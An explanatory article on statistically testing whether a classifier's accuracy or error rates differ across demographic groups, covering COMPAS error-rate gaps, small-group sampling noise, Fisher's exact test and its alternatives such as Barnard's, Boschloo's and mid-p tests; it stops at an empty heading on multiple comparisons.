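# Testing whether a classifier's accuracy differs across demographic groups: exact tests, multiple comparisons and small subgroups

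## Accuracy gaps between groups and how chance produces them

A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a face on CCTV belongs to someone on file. It can work better for some people than for others. To check, an auditor runs it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. The auditor then compares the share of cases the classifier gets right for people of different races, sexes, ages or levels of education. The accuracy gap is the difference in this share between two groups.

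A test set is a sample, and it often contains few members of some groups. Even if a classifier works equally well for two groups, its accuracy in a sample will rarely be exactly the same for both, so the auditor has to decide whether the observed gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Some accuracy gaps are very large. The National Physical Laboratory's *Cognitec NPL Equitability Report* (2025) evaluated the face recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The false match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, as Tom Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Smaller gaps are harder to judge, as are gaps between groups so small that even a wide gap could be due to chance.

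### The confusion matrix and its denominators

Suppose the classifier answers a yes-or-no question. Each person in the test set then falls into one of four cells, depending on the prediction and the truth. The table of the four counts is called the confusion matrix. The matrix below is for an invented group of 100 people, 10 of whom have the condition the classifier is meant to detect.

| | Prediction: yes | Prediction: no | Total |
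|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: yes | 7 true positives | 3 false negatives | 10 |
| Truth: no | 9 false positives | 81 true negatives | 90 |

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of people: (7 + 81) / 100, or 88%. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people whose true answer is no: 9 / 90, or 10%. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people whose true answer is yes: 3 / 10, or 30%. An error-rate gap is a difference between two groups in either the false positive rate or the false negative rate.

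All 100 members of this group count toward its accuracy, but only the 10 whose true answer is yes count toward its false negative rate. One more miss therefore lowers accuracy by one percentage point and raises the false negative rate by ten. An auditor who reports "n = 100" beside the 30% false negative rate overstates the sample size by a factor of ten. If nobody in a group has a true answer of yes, its false negative rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but its accuracy can still be calculated.

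A classifier can also be accurate without being useful. One that answered "no" to everyone in this group would be 90% accurate, two percentage points better than the one in the table, but would miss every person it was supposed to find. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts no traffic fatality, which is usually right but useless for judging risk.

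### Similar accuracy with opposite errors

A classifier can have nearly the same accuracy for two groups but very different false positive and false negative rates. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with two years of later criminal records, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The rates below come from its published counts.

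| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Share with a medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% |

The accuracy gap is about 3 points, but the gap in false positive rates is 21 points, and the gap in false negative rates is 20 points in the other direction. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low one. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so fewer errors of one kind can offset more of the other, and an audit that looked only at accuracy would have missed the two larger gaps.

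These error-rate gaps have survived a correction to the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) fixed a flaw in how ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff, and found the false positive rates unchanged and the false negative rates very similar. What the gaps mean is a separate dispute. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. As *Bias in the Machine?* recounts, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a tool cannot in general satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. (ProPublica also wrote that the tool "correctly predicted recidivism" for 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants. Those figures are precision, the share of people with a higher-risk score who did reoffend. They are easy to mistake for accuracy.)

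The bottom row of the table gives the selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives a particular prediction, right or wrong. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines from 1978, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's (Stanford MSE 125, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*). *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) works through an example in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another. The rates are 30% and 40%, and their ratio of 75% fails the rule. These counts don't show whether any of the decisions were correct. If 30% of the first group and 40% of the second truly qualify, a perfect classifier will produce exactly this selection gap with no accuracy gap.

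### The gap in the sample and the gap in the population

*Classification* defines accuracy as the probability that the prediction matches the truth for someone drawn from the whole population. Nobody observes this true accuracy, which a test set only estimates. The true gap is the difference between two groups' true accuracies. It is fixed, but the gap in the sample changes with every new sample because each contains different people.

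An invented audit, called the example audit from here on, has a test set of 400 people in five race groups of 240, 80, 40, 28 and 12. The auditor also has records of each person's sex (two categories), education (three levels) and age (four bands). A subgroup is any set of people who share one or more of these attributes. Combining all four attributes gives 120 subgroups with an average of 3.3 people each, so somebody might ask about subgroups much smaller than the race group of 12.

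The classifier is right for 216 of the 240 people in the largest race group (90%) and for 9 of the 12 in the smallest (75%), an accuracy gap of 15 percentage points.

At 90% accuracy, the expected number of correct predictions in a group of 12 is 10.8, so the gap amounts to fewer than two people. One more correct prediction would have raised the small group's accuracy to 83.3%, and two more would have raised it to 91.7%, above the largest group's. In the group of 240, changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.4 points.

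To see how easily chance could account for the two people, suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% for everyone and each person in the small group is an independent draw. The number of correct predictions then follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. The probability of 9 or fewer correct out of 12 is 11%, so about one such sample in nine would show a gap at least this bad even though the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. The probability of 12 out of 12 is 28%, and an auditor who saw that result might wrongly conclude that the classifier favours the group. For 240 people with the same true accuracy, the probability of scoring 75% or lower is less than one in a billion.

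The variance of a group's average score equals the variance of the individual scores divided by the number of people in the group. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) derives this rule to explain why sparse groups call for caution. The square root of the average's variance is its standard deviation, which measures how far a group's measured accuracy typically falls from its true value. The rule gives the following results for the race groups in the example audit.

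| People in group | Effect of one person on accuracy | Accuracy values possible | Standard deviation if true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.4 points | 241 | 1.9 points |
| 80 | 1.3 points | 81 | 3.4 points |
| 40 | 2.5 points | 41 | 4.7 points |
| 28 | 3.6 points | 29 | 5.7 points |
| 12 | 8.3 points | 13 | 8.7 points |

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) objects that a fixed rule such as "a gap above 10 points is unfair" treats a subgroup of 10 people like one of 10,000. The paper instead tests whether sampling noise could plausibly have produced the gap, so the threshold depends on the size of the group. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a subgroup of only a few people may never yield conclusive evidence, however large the disparity. In a subgroup of one, for example, a single error puts accuracy at 0%,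 90 points below the largest group, yet a classifier with 90% true accuracy will make that error for one person in ten.

### Small groups can take only a few values

Accuracy in a small group can also take only a few values. A group of 12 scores 83.3% with 10 correct classifications and 91.7% with 11, so it cannot score 90%. The largest group in the example audit scored 90%, so the group of 12 could not have matched it exactly.

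Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied this effect across 21 metrics. They began by counting how many confusion matrices a group of n people can produce, which is (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6. That gives 455 for 12 people and more than 2.3 million for 240. In 13 of the 455, the false negative rate is undefined because nobody in the group has a true answer of yes.

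With so few possible outcomes, adding one person to a group can abruptly change its odds of reaching a given score. Briscoe and colleagues call such scores jagged. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90%. To score at least 90% on a group of nine, it must classify everyone correctly, which has a probability of 39%. On a group of ten it can make one mistake, and the probability rises to 74%. An auditor who used "at least 90% in every group" as a pass mark would therefore favor group sizes for which 90% is a whole number of people, such as ten or twenty.

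Briscoe and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using the COMPAS figures and a classifier they trained on US income records. For each group, they simulated a million samples at each size from 5 to 150 and compared the scores with those of the full group. They report significant bias below 50 people and negligible bias by about 100. Three of the five race groups in the example audit have fewer than 50 people.

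Plain accuracy is unbiased in the classical statistical sense, because its average over many random samples equals the true accuracy at any group size. Small groups therefore do not score too low on average. Briscoe and colleagues distinguish their use of "bias" from this classical one. A small group's score can take fewer values and lands far from the true accuracy more often. Even 100 people is not a safe group size for an audit. At 90% true accuracy, the standard deviation of the score is still 3 percentage points, as large as the accuracy gap in the COMPAS data.

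### What a test reports

The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) mentions settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In an audit, "significant" normally refers to the result of a hypothesis test, so a reader needs some vocabulary to interpret it.

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that two groups have the same true accuracy. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. The 11% above is only a rough p-value for the example audit, because it counts only worse accuracy in the small group and treats the largest group's 90% as exactly known. Briscoe and colleagues propose a test that also makes the second simplification, but Fisher's exact test does not. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below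 the significance level, or alpha, which is often 0.05 and is supposed to be fixed before the auditor sees the data.

By this rough calculation, the gap in the example audit is not significant at the 0.05 level. If the classifier had been wrong about one more person, leaving 8 correct out of 12, the p-value would have been 0.026 and the auditor would have declared a significant gap.

A test gives a false positive when it indicates a gap although the true accuracies are equal, and a false negative when it misses a gap that exists. The same terms are used for a classifier's mistakes about people. For example, a classifier's false positive might be an undeserved high score for a defendant, whereas a test's false positive is an unfounded conclusion about the classifier. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists. The size must be stated because a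 test with ample power for a 30-point gap may have almost none for a 5-point one.

The most common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the example audit, that would mean an 11% chance that the classifier is fair and an 89% chance that it is not. But the p-value is calculated by assuming that true accuracy is equal, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *The ASA Statement on p values*, from the American Statistical Association, also rejects this reading. Equal accuracy would also not be enough to make the classifier fair, as the COMPAS error rates show.

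Suppose auditors test 100 classifiers, of which 80 are equally accurate across groups and 20 have a real gap. The test has a 50% chance of detecting each real gap. At a significance level of 0.05, the auditors should expect 4 false positives and 10 correct detections, so 4 of the 14 significant results, or 29%, are wrong. If instead 80 classifiers have a real gap and 20 do not, the same test at the same threshold should give 1 false positive and 40 correct detections, so about 2% of the significant results are wrong. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the p-value alone how likely a particular classifier is to have a gap, because that also depends on how common gaps are among the classifiers tested.

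People with statistical training make this mistake too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same mistake in every kind of group, from students to statisticians. In one of those studies, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered that a significant result neither proves a hypothesis nor gives its probability.

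Greenland and colleagues warn that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not just the null hypothesis. For example, the test set has to be roughly a random sample, and nobody can have chosen the comparison because it looked striking. An auditor who scans five race groups, notices the 75%, and only then decides to test the group of 12 violates the second assumption.

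## Fisher's exact test for a small group

The rough p-value of 11% for the example audit depends on the assumption that the largest group's true accuracy is exactly 90%. Fisher's exact test, which Ronald Fisher devised in the 1930s, doesn't need that assumption. It treats the total number of errors in the two groups as fixed and gives the probability that at least as many of them as were observed would fall in the small group by chance.

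The test is common in medicine, especially in small trials. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, searched the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and found about 2,300 analyses that used it, or 25% to 30% of the registry's two-group comparisons of yes-or-no or categorical outcomes.

### Counting the possible tables

The test works on a two-by-two table of group against result. For the smallest and largest race groups in the example audit, the table is:

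| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Largest group | 24 | 216 | 240 |
| Total | 27 | 225 | 252 |

Fisher's exact test treats the table's row and column totals, called the margins, as fixed. Here the margins are 12 people in one group, 240 in the other, 27 errors and 225 correct predictions. Any single cell then determines the rest. If the small group has 3 errors, the large group must have 24, and the correct predictions follow by subtraction. Only 13 tables are possible, one for each number of errors from 0 to 12 in the small group.

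Now suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that an error is as likely for a person in one group as for a person in the other. The 27 errors then fall on a random 27 of the 252 people. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The errors can fall in C(252, 27) ways, all equally likely. To put k of them in the small group, chance must pick k of its 12 people and 27 − k of the other 240. The probability of k errors in the small group is therefore

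P(k) = C(12, k) × C(240, 27 − k) / C(252, 27)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. It also describes the number of aces in a hand of cards.

The formula gives the same probability whether the classifier is right 90% of the time or 60%, because it does not depend on the overall error rate. Let q be the unknown probability of an error, the same for everyone. By the binomial distribution, the probability of k errors in the small group and 27 − k in the large one is C(12, k) × C(240, 27 − k) × q²⁷ × (1 − q)²²⁵. The probability of 27 errors in total is C(252, 27) × q²⁷ × (1 − q)²²⁵. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of the split given the total, and the terms in q cancel. The test is called exact because this calculation uses no large-sample approximation.

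For the example audit the formula gives these probabilities:

| Errors in the small group | Errors in the large group | Probability | Probability of at least this many in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 24.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 26 | 37.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 24 | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 23 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41% | 0.46% |
| 6 or more | 21 or fewer | 0.05% | 0.05% |

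The auditor observed 3 errors in the small group. The probabilities of outcomes at least this extreme, from 3 to 12 errors, add up to a p-value of 0.125. If the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, one in eight samples with 27 total errors would have 3 or more in the small group. The p-value is slightly higher than the rough 11% because the test in effect uses the combined error rate of both groups, 27 out of 252 or 10.7%, rather than 10%.

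If the largest group still had 24 errors, 4 errors among the 12 people in the small group would give a p-value of 0.032, 5 would give 0.0064 and 6 would give 0.0010. With these group sizes, an accuracy gap of 23 points is significant at the 0.05 level, but a gap of 15 points is not.

### Two rules for a two-sided p-value

The sum above covers only tables in which the small group does badly. An auditor who would also have reported a gap in the other direction needs a two-sided p-value, which counts extreme outcomes at both ends. Because the distribution is lopsided, it is not obvious which outcomes at the low end are as extreme as 3 errors at the high end. Two rules for deciding this are in common use.

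One rule for the two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* describes this as a recommended method, and the statistical packages R and SAS use it by default. The observed table has a probability of 9.7%. The tables with 0, 1 and 2 errors are more probable, so the rule excludes them and the two-sided p-value is 0.125, the same as the one-sided p-value. The other rule doubles the one-sided p-value, which gives 0.25.

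The choice between summing and doubling can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. With 4 errors in the small group and 24 in the large one, summing gives a p-value of 0.032 and doubling gives 0.065, so only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Doubling does not always give the larger value. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, give an example with 8 successes out of 14 in one group and 1 out of 7 in the other, where summing gives 0.159 and doubling gives 0.157.

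Fay and Hunsberger prefer doubling, because people who find a significant difference almost always then say which group is worse off. At a significance level of 0.05, doubling limits the probability of wrongly declaring the small group worse served to 2.5%, and does the same for the large group. Summing only limits the total of the two probabilities to 5%. With the 27 errors in the example audit, that whole allowance goes to one side, so the test can find a significant difference in only one direction. An auditor who uses the summing rule should know this before calling the test two-sided in a report. The p-values below follow the summing rule unless the text says otherwise.

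### Where the chi-square approximation fails

Most introductory courses teach a different test for such tables, Pearson's chi-square test. It compares the count in each cell with the count expected if both groups had the same error rate. The test statistic is the sum of the four squared differences, each divided by its expected count. The p-value comes from a smooth curve, the chi-square distribution, which only approximates the statistic's true distribution. The approximation is good when all the expected counts are large.

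In the example audit, the expected number of errors in the small group is 12 × 27 / 252, or 1.29. The actual number must be a whole number, and it can fall below the expected number by only 1.29 but exceed it by more than 10. A smooth curve derived from the symmetrical normal distribution describes such a count badly, especially in the far tail, where the p-values are small. The table compares the tests when the largest group has 24 errors.

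| Errors among the 12 | Fisher, summing | Fisher, doubling | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.00003 |

With 5 errors the chi-square p-value is about an eighth of the exact one, and with 6 it is about a thirtieth. This matters most to an auditor who tests several groups and divides alpha among the tests. For four comparisons the threshold would be 0.0125, and 4 errors would be significant by the chi-square test but not by Fisher's.

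A common rule of thumb is to use the chi-square test only if every expected count is at least 5. At an overall error rate of 10.7%, a group needs 47 people to have 5 expected errors, so three of the five race groups in the example audit would be too small. A more accurate classifier needs a larger group, and at 99% accuracy the group would need 500 people.

Frank Yates proposed a correction that shrinks each difference between observed and expected counts by half a person before squaring it. For 3 errors, it raises the chi-square p-value from 0.101 to 0.246, close to the doubled Fisher value. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015) point out in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* that most of the objections to Fisher's test also apply to the corrected chi-square test, because the correction brings its results closer to Fisher's.

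### Fisher's test in studies of classifiers

People with Parkinson's disease can record themselves at home tapping their fingers, smiling or reading a sentence aloud, and software can look for symptoms in the recordings. Islam, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, built classifiers that grade such recordings as poor, borderline or good, and compared their error rates by sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis. They used a z test for two proportions where the groups were large enough, and Fisher's test elsewhere. (With two groups, the usual z test is the chi-square test in another form.)

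In one of their comparisons, which used a lenient setting that counted borderline recordings as good, the speech classifier was wrong about 4 of 44 recordings from men and 1 of 57 from women. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.16 for these counts, whereas a z test would have given 0.09. Neither is significant, but five errors are too few for the z test's normal approximation, and a reader who saw 0.09 might well have thought the gap nearly established.

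The results differed for ethnicity. Each non-White group had so few participants that Islam and colleagues combined them, and even the combined group was often too small for a z test. Fisher's test showed that the speech classifier made significantly more errors on recordings from non-White participants (p < 0.01 for the three grades, p < 0.001 when borderline counted as poor). The smile classifier also showed a significant gap when borderline counted as poor (p < 0.05), but the finger-tapping classifier did not. Possible causes of the speech gap include accent, dialect, microphones and the speech recognition software that supplied some of the classifier's inputs.

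An exact test accounts for small numbers, so they do not explain the speech gap, but they do limit what can be concluded from it. The test compared White participants with everyone else, so it cannot identify which groups the classifier performs poorly on. It was also one of several dozen comparisons. Islam and colleagues call the subgroup results preliminary.

A comparison with a very small group can reveal little, as a related study shows. In *Multimodal Remote Digital Phenotyping for Detecting and Tracking Early Parkinsonian Change*, Adnan, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise people who carry a gene variant that raises the risk of Parkinson's but have not been diagnosed with it. On the test set, it misclassified 10 of 135 samples from White participants (7.4%) and 1 of 20 from non-White participants (5.0%). The reported p-value is 1.00 after correction for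 several tests, and it would be 1.00 without correction. Given 11 errors in total, the most probable number among the 20 is 1, so every other possible table is at least as extreme. With the same total, the difference would have been significant only if the classifier had misclassified at least 4 of the 20, an error rate of 20% against 5% for the White participants. Adnan and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons for this reason.

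Fisher's test can also compare outcomes other than errors. Buda, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps*, applied it to data from a trial of a wellbeing app with students at the London School of Economics. Over four weeks, wellbeing dropped by at least one level for 7 of 85 women and 6 of 43 other participants. The odds of a drop were 1.8 times as high for the participants who were not women, which they described as a large difference but not a statistically significant one (p = 0.359).

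They then tested the app's recommendations. Women clicked on 128 of the 2,431 activities recommended to them (5.3%), and other participants on 27 of 789 (3.4%). Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.035, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The test also treats thousands of recommendations as independent, although they went to at most 219 people. The sample is large enough for the chi-square test, which gives 0.036. Fisher's test is valid at any sample size, and in large samples the choice between the two tests makes little difference.

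Buda and colleagues also tested a model that predicts falls in wellbeing, and compared its selection rates, meaning how often it predicted a fall for each group. To test accuracy instead, an auditor has to put correct and wrong predictions in the columns of the table.

### More than two groups

The same counting works for several groups. The probability of a table is the product of C(n, k) over the groups, divided by the number of ways to place all the errors among all the people, where n is the number of people in a group and k is the number of errors in that group. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. Doubling a one-sided p-value doesn't work with three or more groups, because the tables have no single order from one extreme to the other.

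Adnan and colleagues compared a classifier's errors across age groups. It was wrong about 3 of 21 samples from people aged 20 to 39, 4 of 44 from those aged 40 to 59, and 2 of 80 from those aged 60 to 79. They used a chi-square test, although the expected numbers of errors were only 1.3, 2.7 and just under 5. The published counts give a chi-square p-value of 0.088 before correction for several tests. The nine errors can be divided among the three groups in 55 ways, and adding up the probabilities of the divisions no more probable than the observed one gives an exact p-value of 0.061. The chi-square test made the evidence look weaker than it was, the opposite of its error in the example audit, so an auditor cannot assume that it always exaggerates the evidence.

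A significant result for several groups means only that their true accuracies are not all equal. To find out which group differs, the auditor has to make further comparisons.

### Two classifiers tested on the same people

Fisher's test is for comparing separate groups of people, so it is the wrong test for comparing two classifiers on the same people, for example to check whether a new version works better for a group than the old one.

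The first classifier was wrong about 24 of the 240 people in the largest group. Suppose a developer offers the auditor a second classifier that is wrong about 15 of them. Fisher's test would treat these as results from 480 different people and give a p-value of about 0.18. But both classifiers were tested on the same 240 people, and they probably share many errors because some people are hard for any classifier to get right. Suppose both are wrong about 12 people, the first alone is wrong about 12 more, and the second alone is wrong about 3.

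McNemar's test uses only the 15 people whom exactly one classifier gets right, since the others don't help to show which classifier is more accurate. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that is right for any of these 15 people, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses is 1.8%, and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.035. The evidence that the second classifier is better for this group is much stronger than it appears from Fisher's test.

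This exact version of McNemar's test is too conservative, as is Fisher's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact McNemar test's false positive rate was often half the nominal level or lower, and advises against using the test at all. The paper recommends the mid-p variant, whose false positive rate stayed within the nominal level in all 9,595 scenarios it examined. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses this variant and calculates its p-value by subtracting half the probability of the exact split observed from the one-sided p-value, then doubling the result. For a split of 12 to 3, this lowers the p-value from 0.035 to 0.021.

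### Why Fisher's test is conservative

A test at the 0.05 level should give a false positive 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. Fisher's test usually gives one less often, so statisticians call it conservative. The table of probabilities for the example audit shows why this happens.

With 27 errors in total, the p-value can take only 13 values. It is 0.125 if the small group has 3 errors and 0.029 if it has 4, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if the small group has 4 or more errors. Under the null hypothesis, this happens 2.9% of the time. Rejecting at 3 errors as well would raise the rate to 12.5%, so the test cannot have a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The doubling rule makes the test more conservative: 4 errors give a p-value of 0.057, so the auditor needs at least 5, and the nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis less than 0.5%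 of the time.

The jumps are just as large at the other end. Even if the classifier is right about all 12 people in the small group and wrong about 27 in the large one, the p-value is 0.37. A perfect score in the small group is too likely to happen by chance, so with 27 errors in total, the test can never show that the classifier is more accurate for that group, even when it is.

The same thing happens in real data, in the speech recordings of Islam and colleagues. With only five errors in the lenient setting, the comparison between men and women could have reached significance only if all five errors had been on recordings from men. If all five had been on recordings from women, the p-value would have been 0.067. The probability of a false positive was 1.4%.

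In principle, an auditor could use a random draw to bring the false positive rate up to exactly 5%. With 27 errors in total, the test would always reject at 4 errors and would reject at 3 errors with a probability of 22%. Fay and Hunsberger explain that a randomised test of this kind is mathematically the best available, but nobody wants to use it. In their example of 1 success out of 6 against 7 out of 9, the randomised test rejects 70.3% of the time at the one-sided 2.5% level, so two analysts with the same data would reach opposite conclusions with a probability of 42%. An audit whose result depends on a random draw would not persuade a regulator or the people in the small group.

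### The dispute over fixed margins

The conservatism comes from fixing the total number of errors, and statisticians have argued for decades about whether to fix it. In the standard illustration of Fisher's test, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She receives eight cups, knows that four had the milk first, and has to name those four, so the design fixes both margins.

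In an audit, by contrast, the auditor may choose how many people to sample from each group but doesn't fix the total number of errors. Here the classifier made 27, but another sample of the same size might contain 22 or 31. In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that fixes only the group sizes and includes every possible combination of error counts. For groups of 12 and 240, that means 13 × 241 = 3,133 possible outcomes, compared with 13 in Fisher's test. The p-value therefore moves in much finer steps, and the test's false-positive rate can come closer to 5%. Choi and colleagues give a smaller example, two groups of 10 with six successes in total, where fixing the total cuts the number of outcomes from 121 to 7.

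Fisher's side replied that the total number of errors carries almost no information about the gap. An auditor who knew only that the classifier made 27 errors among 252 people could estimate its overall accuracy, but could hardly guess whether one group had a higher error rate. Statisticians on this side hold that an analysis should treat anything uninformative about the question as fixed, as it does the sample size. The total does carry some information, so the argument depends on how much is lost by treating it as fixed. Choi and colleagues plotted the likelihood, which measures how well each possible gap would explain the data, for several tables. The total carried practically no information about the direction of the gap when the groups were equal in size, and only slightly more when they were unequal.

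Fisher's test has noticeably less power even though fixing the total loses so little information. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the p-value. Fixing the total barely changes how well the data support one gap over another, but it greatly changes the set of other possible outcomes, and the p-value sums probabilities over that set. They conclude that analysts would do better to report likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the observed data.

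Yates defended Fisher's test in a 1984 paper, and most of the statisticians who commented on it agreed with him, including Barnard, who had long since changed his mind about his own test. According to Fay and Hunsberger, Yates argued that the loss of power comes largely from treating 0.05 as a strict boundary. If someone reports a p-value of 0.125 and lets readers judge it, it doesn't matter that the next smaller possible value is 0.029.

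This is a good answer for a scientist adding to a body of evidence, but a weaker one for an auditor, who often has to decide whether a system passes. If that decision depends on a threshold, the test's actual false positive rate at that threshold matters, and so does the number of real gaps it misses.

### The mid-p value and the tests of Barnard and Boschloo

The simplest way to make Fisher's test less conservative is to count only half the probability of the observed table, which gives the mid-p value. In the example audit, the probability of 4 or more errors is 0.029 and the probability of exactly 3 is 0.097, so the mid-p value is 0.029 + 0.097 / 2, or 0.077.

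That is still not significant. With 27 errors in total, the mid-p test rejects in exactly the same cases as Fisher's test, but the two can differ with other totals. If the largest group had 18 errors instead of 24, and the small group still had 3, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.067 and the mid-p test would give 0.039.

Unlike Fisher's exact test, the mid-p test at a nominal 5% level does not guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less. Among samples with 21 errors in total, it rejects a true null hypothesis 6.7% of the time. Over all possible totals, though, rates above 5% at some totals tend to be balanced by rates below 5% at others. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff for 3,125 combinations of sample size and success rate. In 90% to 95% of them, the test's false positive rate was 5% or less.

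Barnard's test does not fix the total, so the unknown error rate q no longer cancels. The test ranks all possible outcomes from most to least extreme. For each value of q from 0 to 1, it then calculates the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these probabilities, so the false positive rate still cannot exceed alpha, whatever the true error rate is.

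Outcomes can be ranked in many ways. Barnard's method starts with the most extreme outcome, where one group has no errors and the other has only errors. It then adds outcomes one at a time, choosing the eligible outcome that keeps the p-value lowest. This is slow because each step requires computing new p-values. R. D. Boschloo proposed an easier method in 1970, which ranks outcomes by their Fisher p-values.

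Boschloo's test rejects whenever Fisher's test does, and sometimes when Fisher's does not. In the example audit, Fisher's p-value is 0.125. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a Fisher p-value of 0.125 or lower is at most 0.125, and usually less because Fisher's p-value moves in jumps. Boschloo's p-value is the highest value this probability can take for any q, so it is never larger than Fisher's.

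How much power this adds depends on the size of the groups. Baas and colleagues calculated exact power for Fisher's test and several competitors, all guaranteed to keep the one-sided false positive rate at or below 2.5%. One competitor ranks outcomes by their mid-p values. Another, which they designed, uses an optimisation program to choose the set of outcomes that gives the highest average power. The table restates some of their results in terms of accuracy, with the smaller group first.

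| Group sizes | True accuracy | Power of Fisher's test | Power with mid-p ranking | Power of the optimised test | Average lead of the optimised test over Fisher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 | 37% and 99% | 52.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 9.5 points |
| 20 and 80 | 81% and 99% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 81.9% | 4.1 points |
| 60 and 240 | 91% and 99% | 72.1% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 1.8 points |

The middle columns overstate the competitors' advantage over Fisher's test, because Baas and colleagues picked cases in which their own test has at least 80% power, and Fisher's test does especially badly when one accuracy is close to 100%. The last column is a fairer comparison because it averages over all possible accuracies. The lead is substantial for tiny groups and small once the smaller group has 60 people. But Fisher's test never had more power than the optimised test in these comparisons.

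Most of the benefit comes from dropping the fixed total, and the choice among the better alternatives matters less. In the groups of 4 and 16, all the alternatives had identical power. In older comparisons reviewed by Fay and Hunsberger, Barnard's own test came first on average, Boschloo's was close behind, and the mid-p value approximated both well. A careless ranking of outcomes can still reduce power. Baas and colleagues cite work by Mehrotra and colleagues in which some tests of Barnard's type had less power than Fisher's.

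Fisher's test still has practical advantages. Every statistical package includes it, it runs almost instantly, and anyone can check a result by hand from four counts. The optimised test takes up to about two hours to construct for 300 people, but can then be reused for every comparison of the same size. Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test where speed matters, a test of Barnard's type with mid-p ranking where power matters, and the mid-p value where the analyst doesn't need a strict guarantee on the false positive rate. For groups too large for their optimised test, Baas and colleagues also favour the mid-p value if a slight excess of false positives is acceptable.

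Because Fisher's test errs toward missing a gap, a significant result is hard for a developer to dispute, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that no gap exists. A missed gap harms the members of the small group, so an auditor whose job is to protect them has good reason to prefer Boschloo's test or the mid-p value.

The auditor should choose the test before seeing the data. Choi and colleagues used several standard methods to calculate the p-value for one table, with 1 success out of 10 in one group and 5 out of 10 in the other. A likelihood ratio test gave 0.049, the chi-square test 0.051, the mid-p method 0.076, Fisher's two-sided test 0.141 and the chi-square test with Yates's correction 0.143. Only the first is below 0.05, so an auditor who chose the method afterwards could call the difference significant or not.

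## Correcting for many group comparisons

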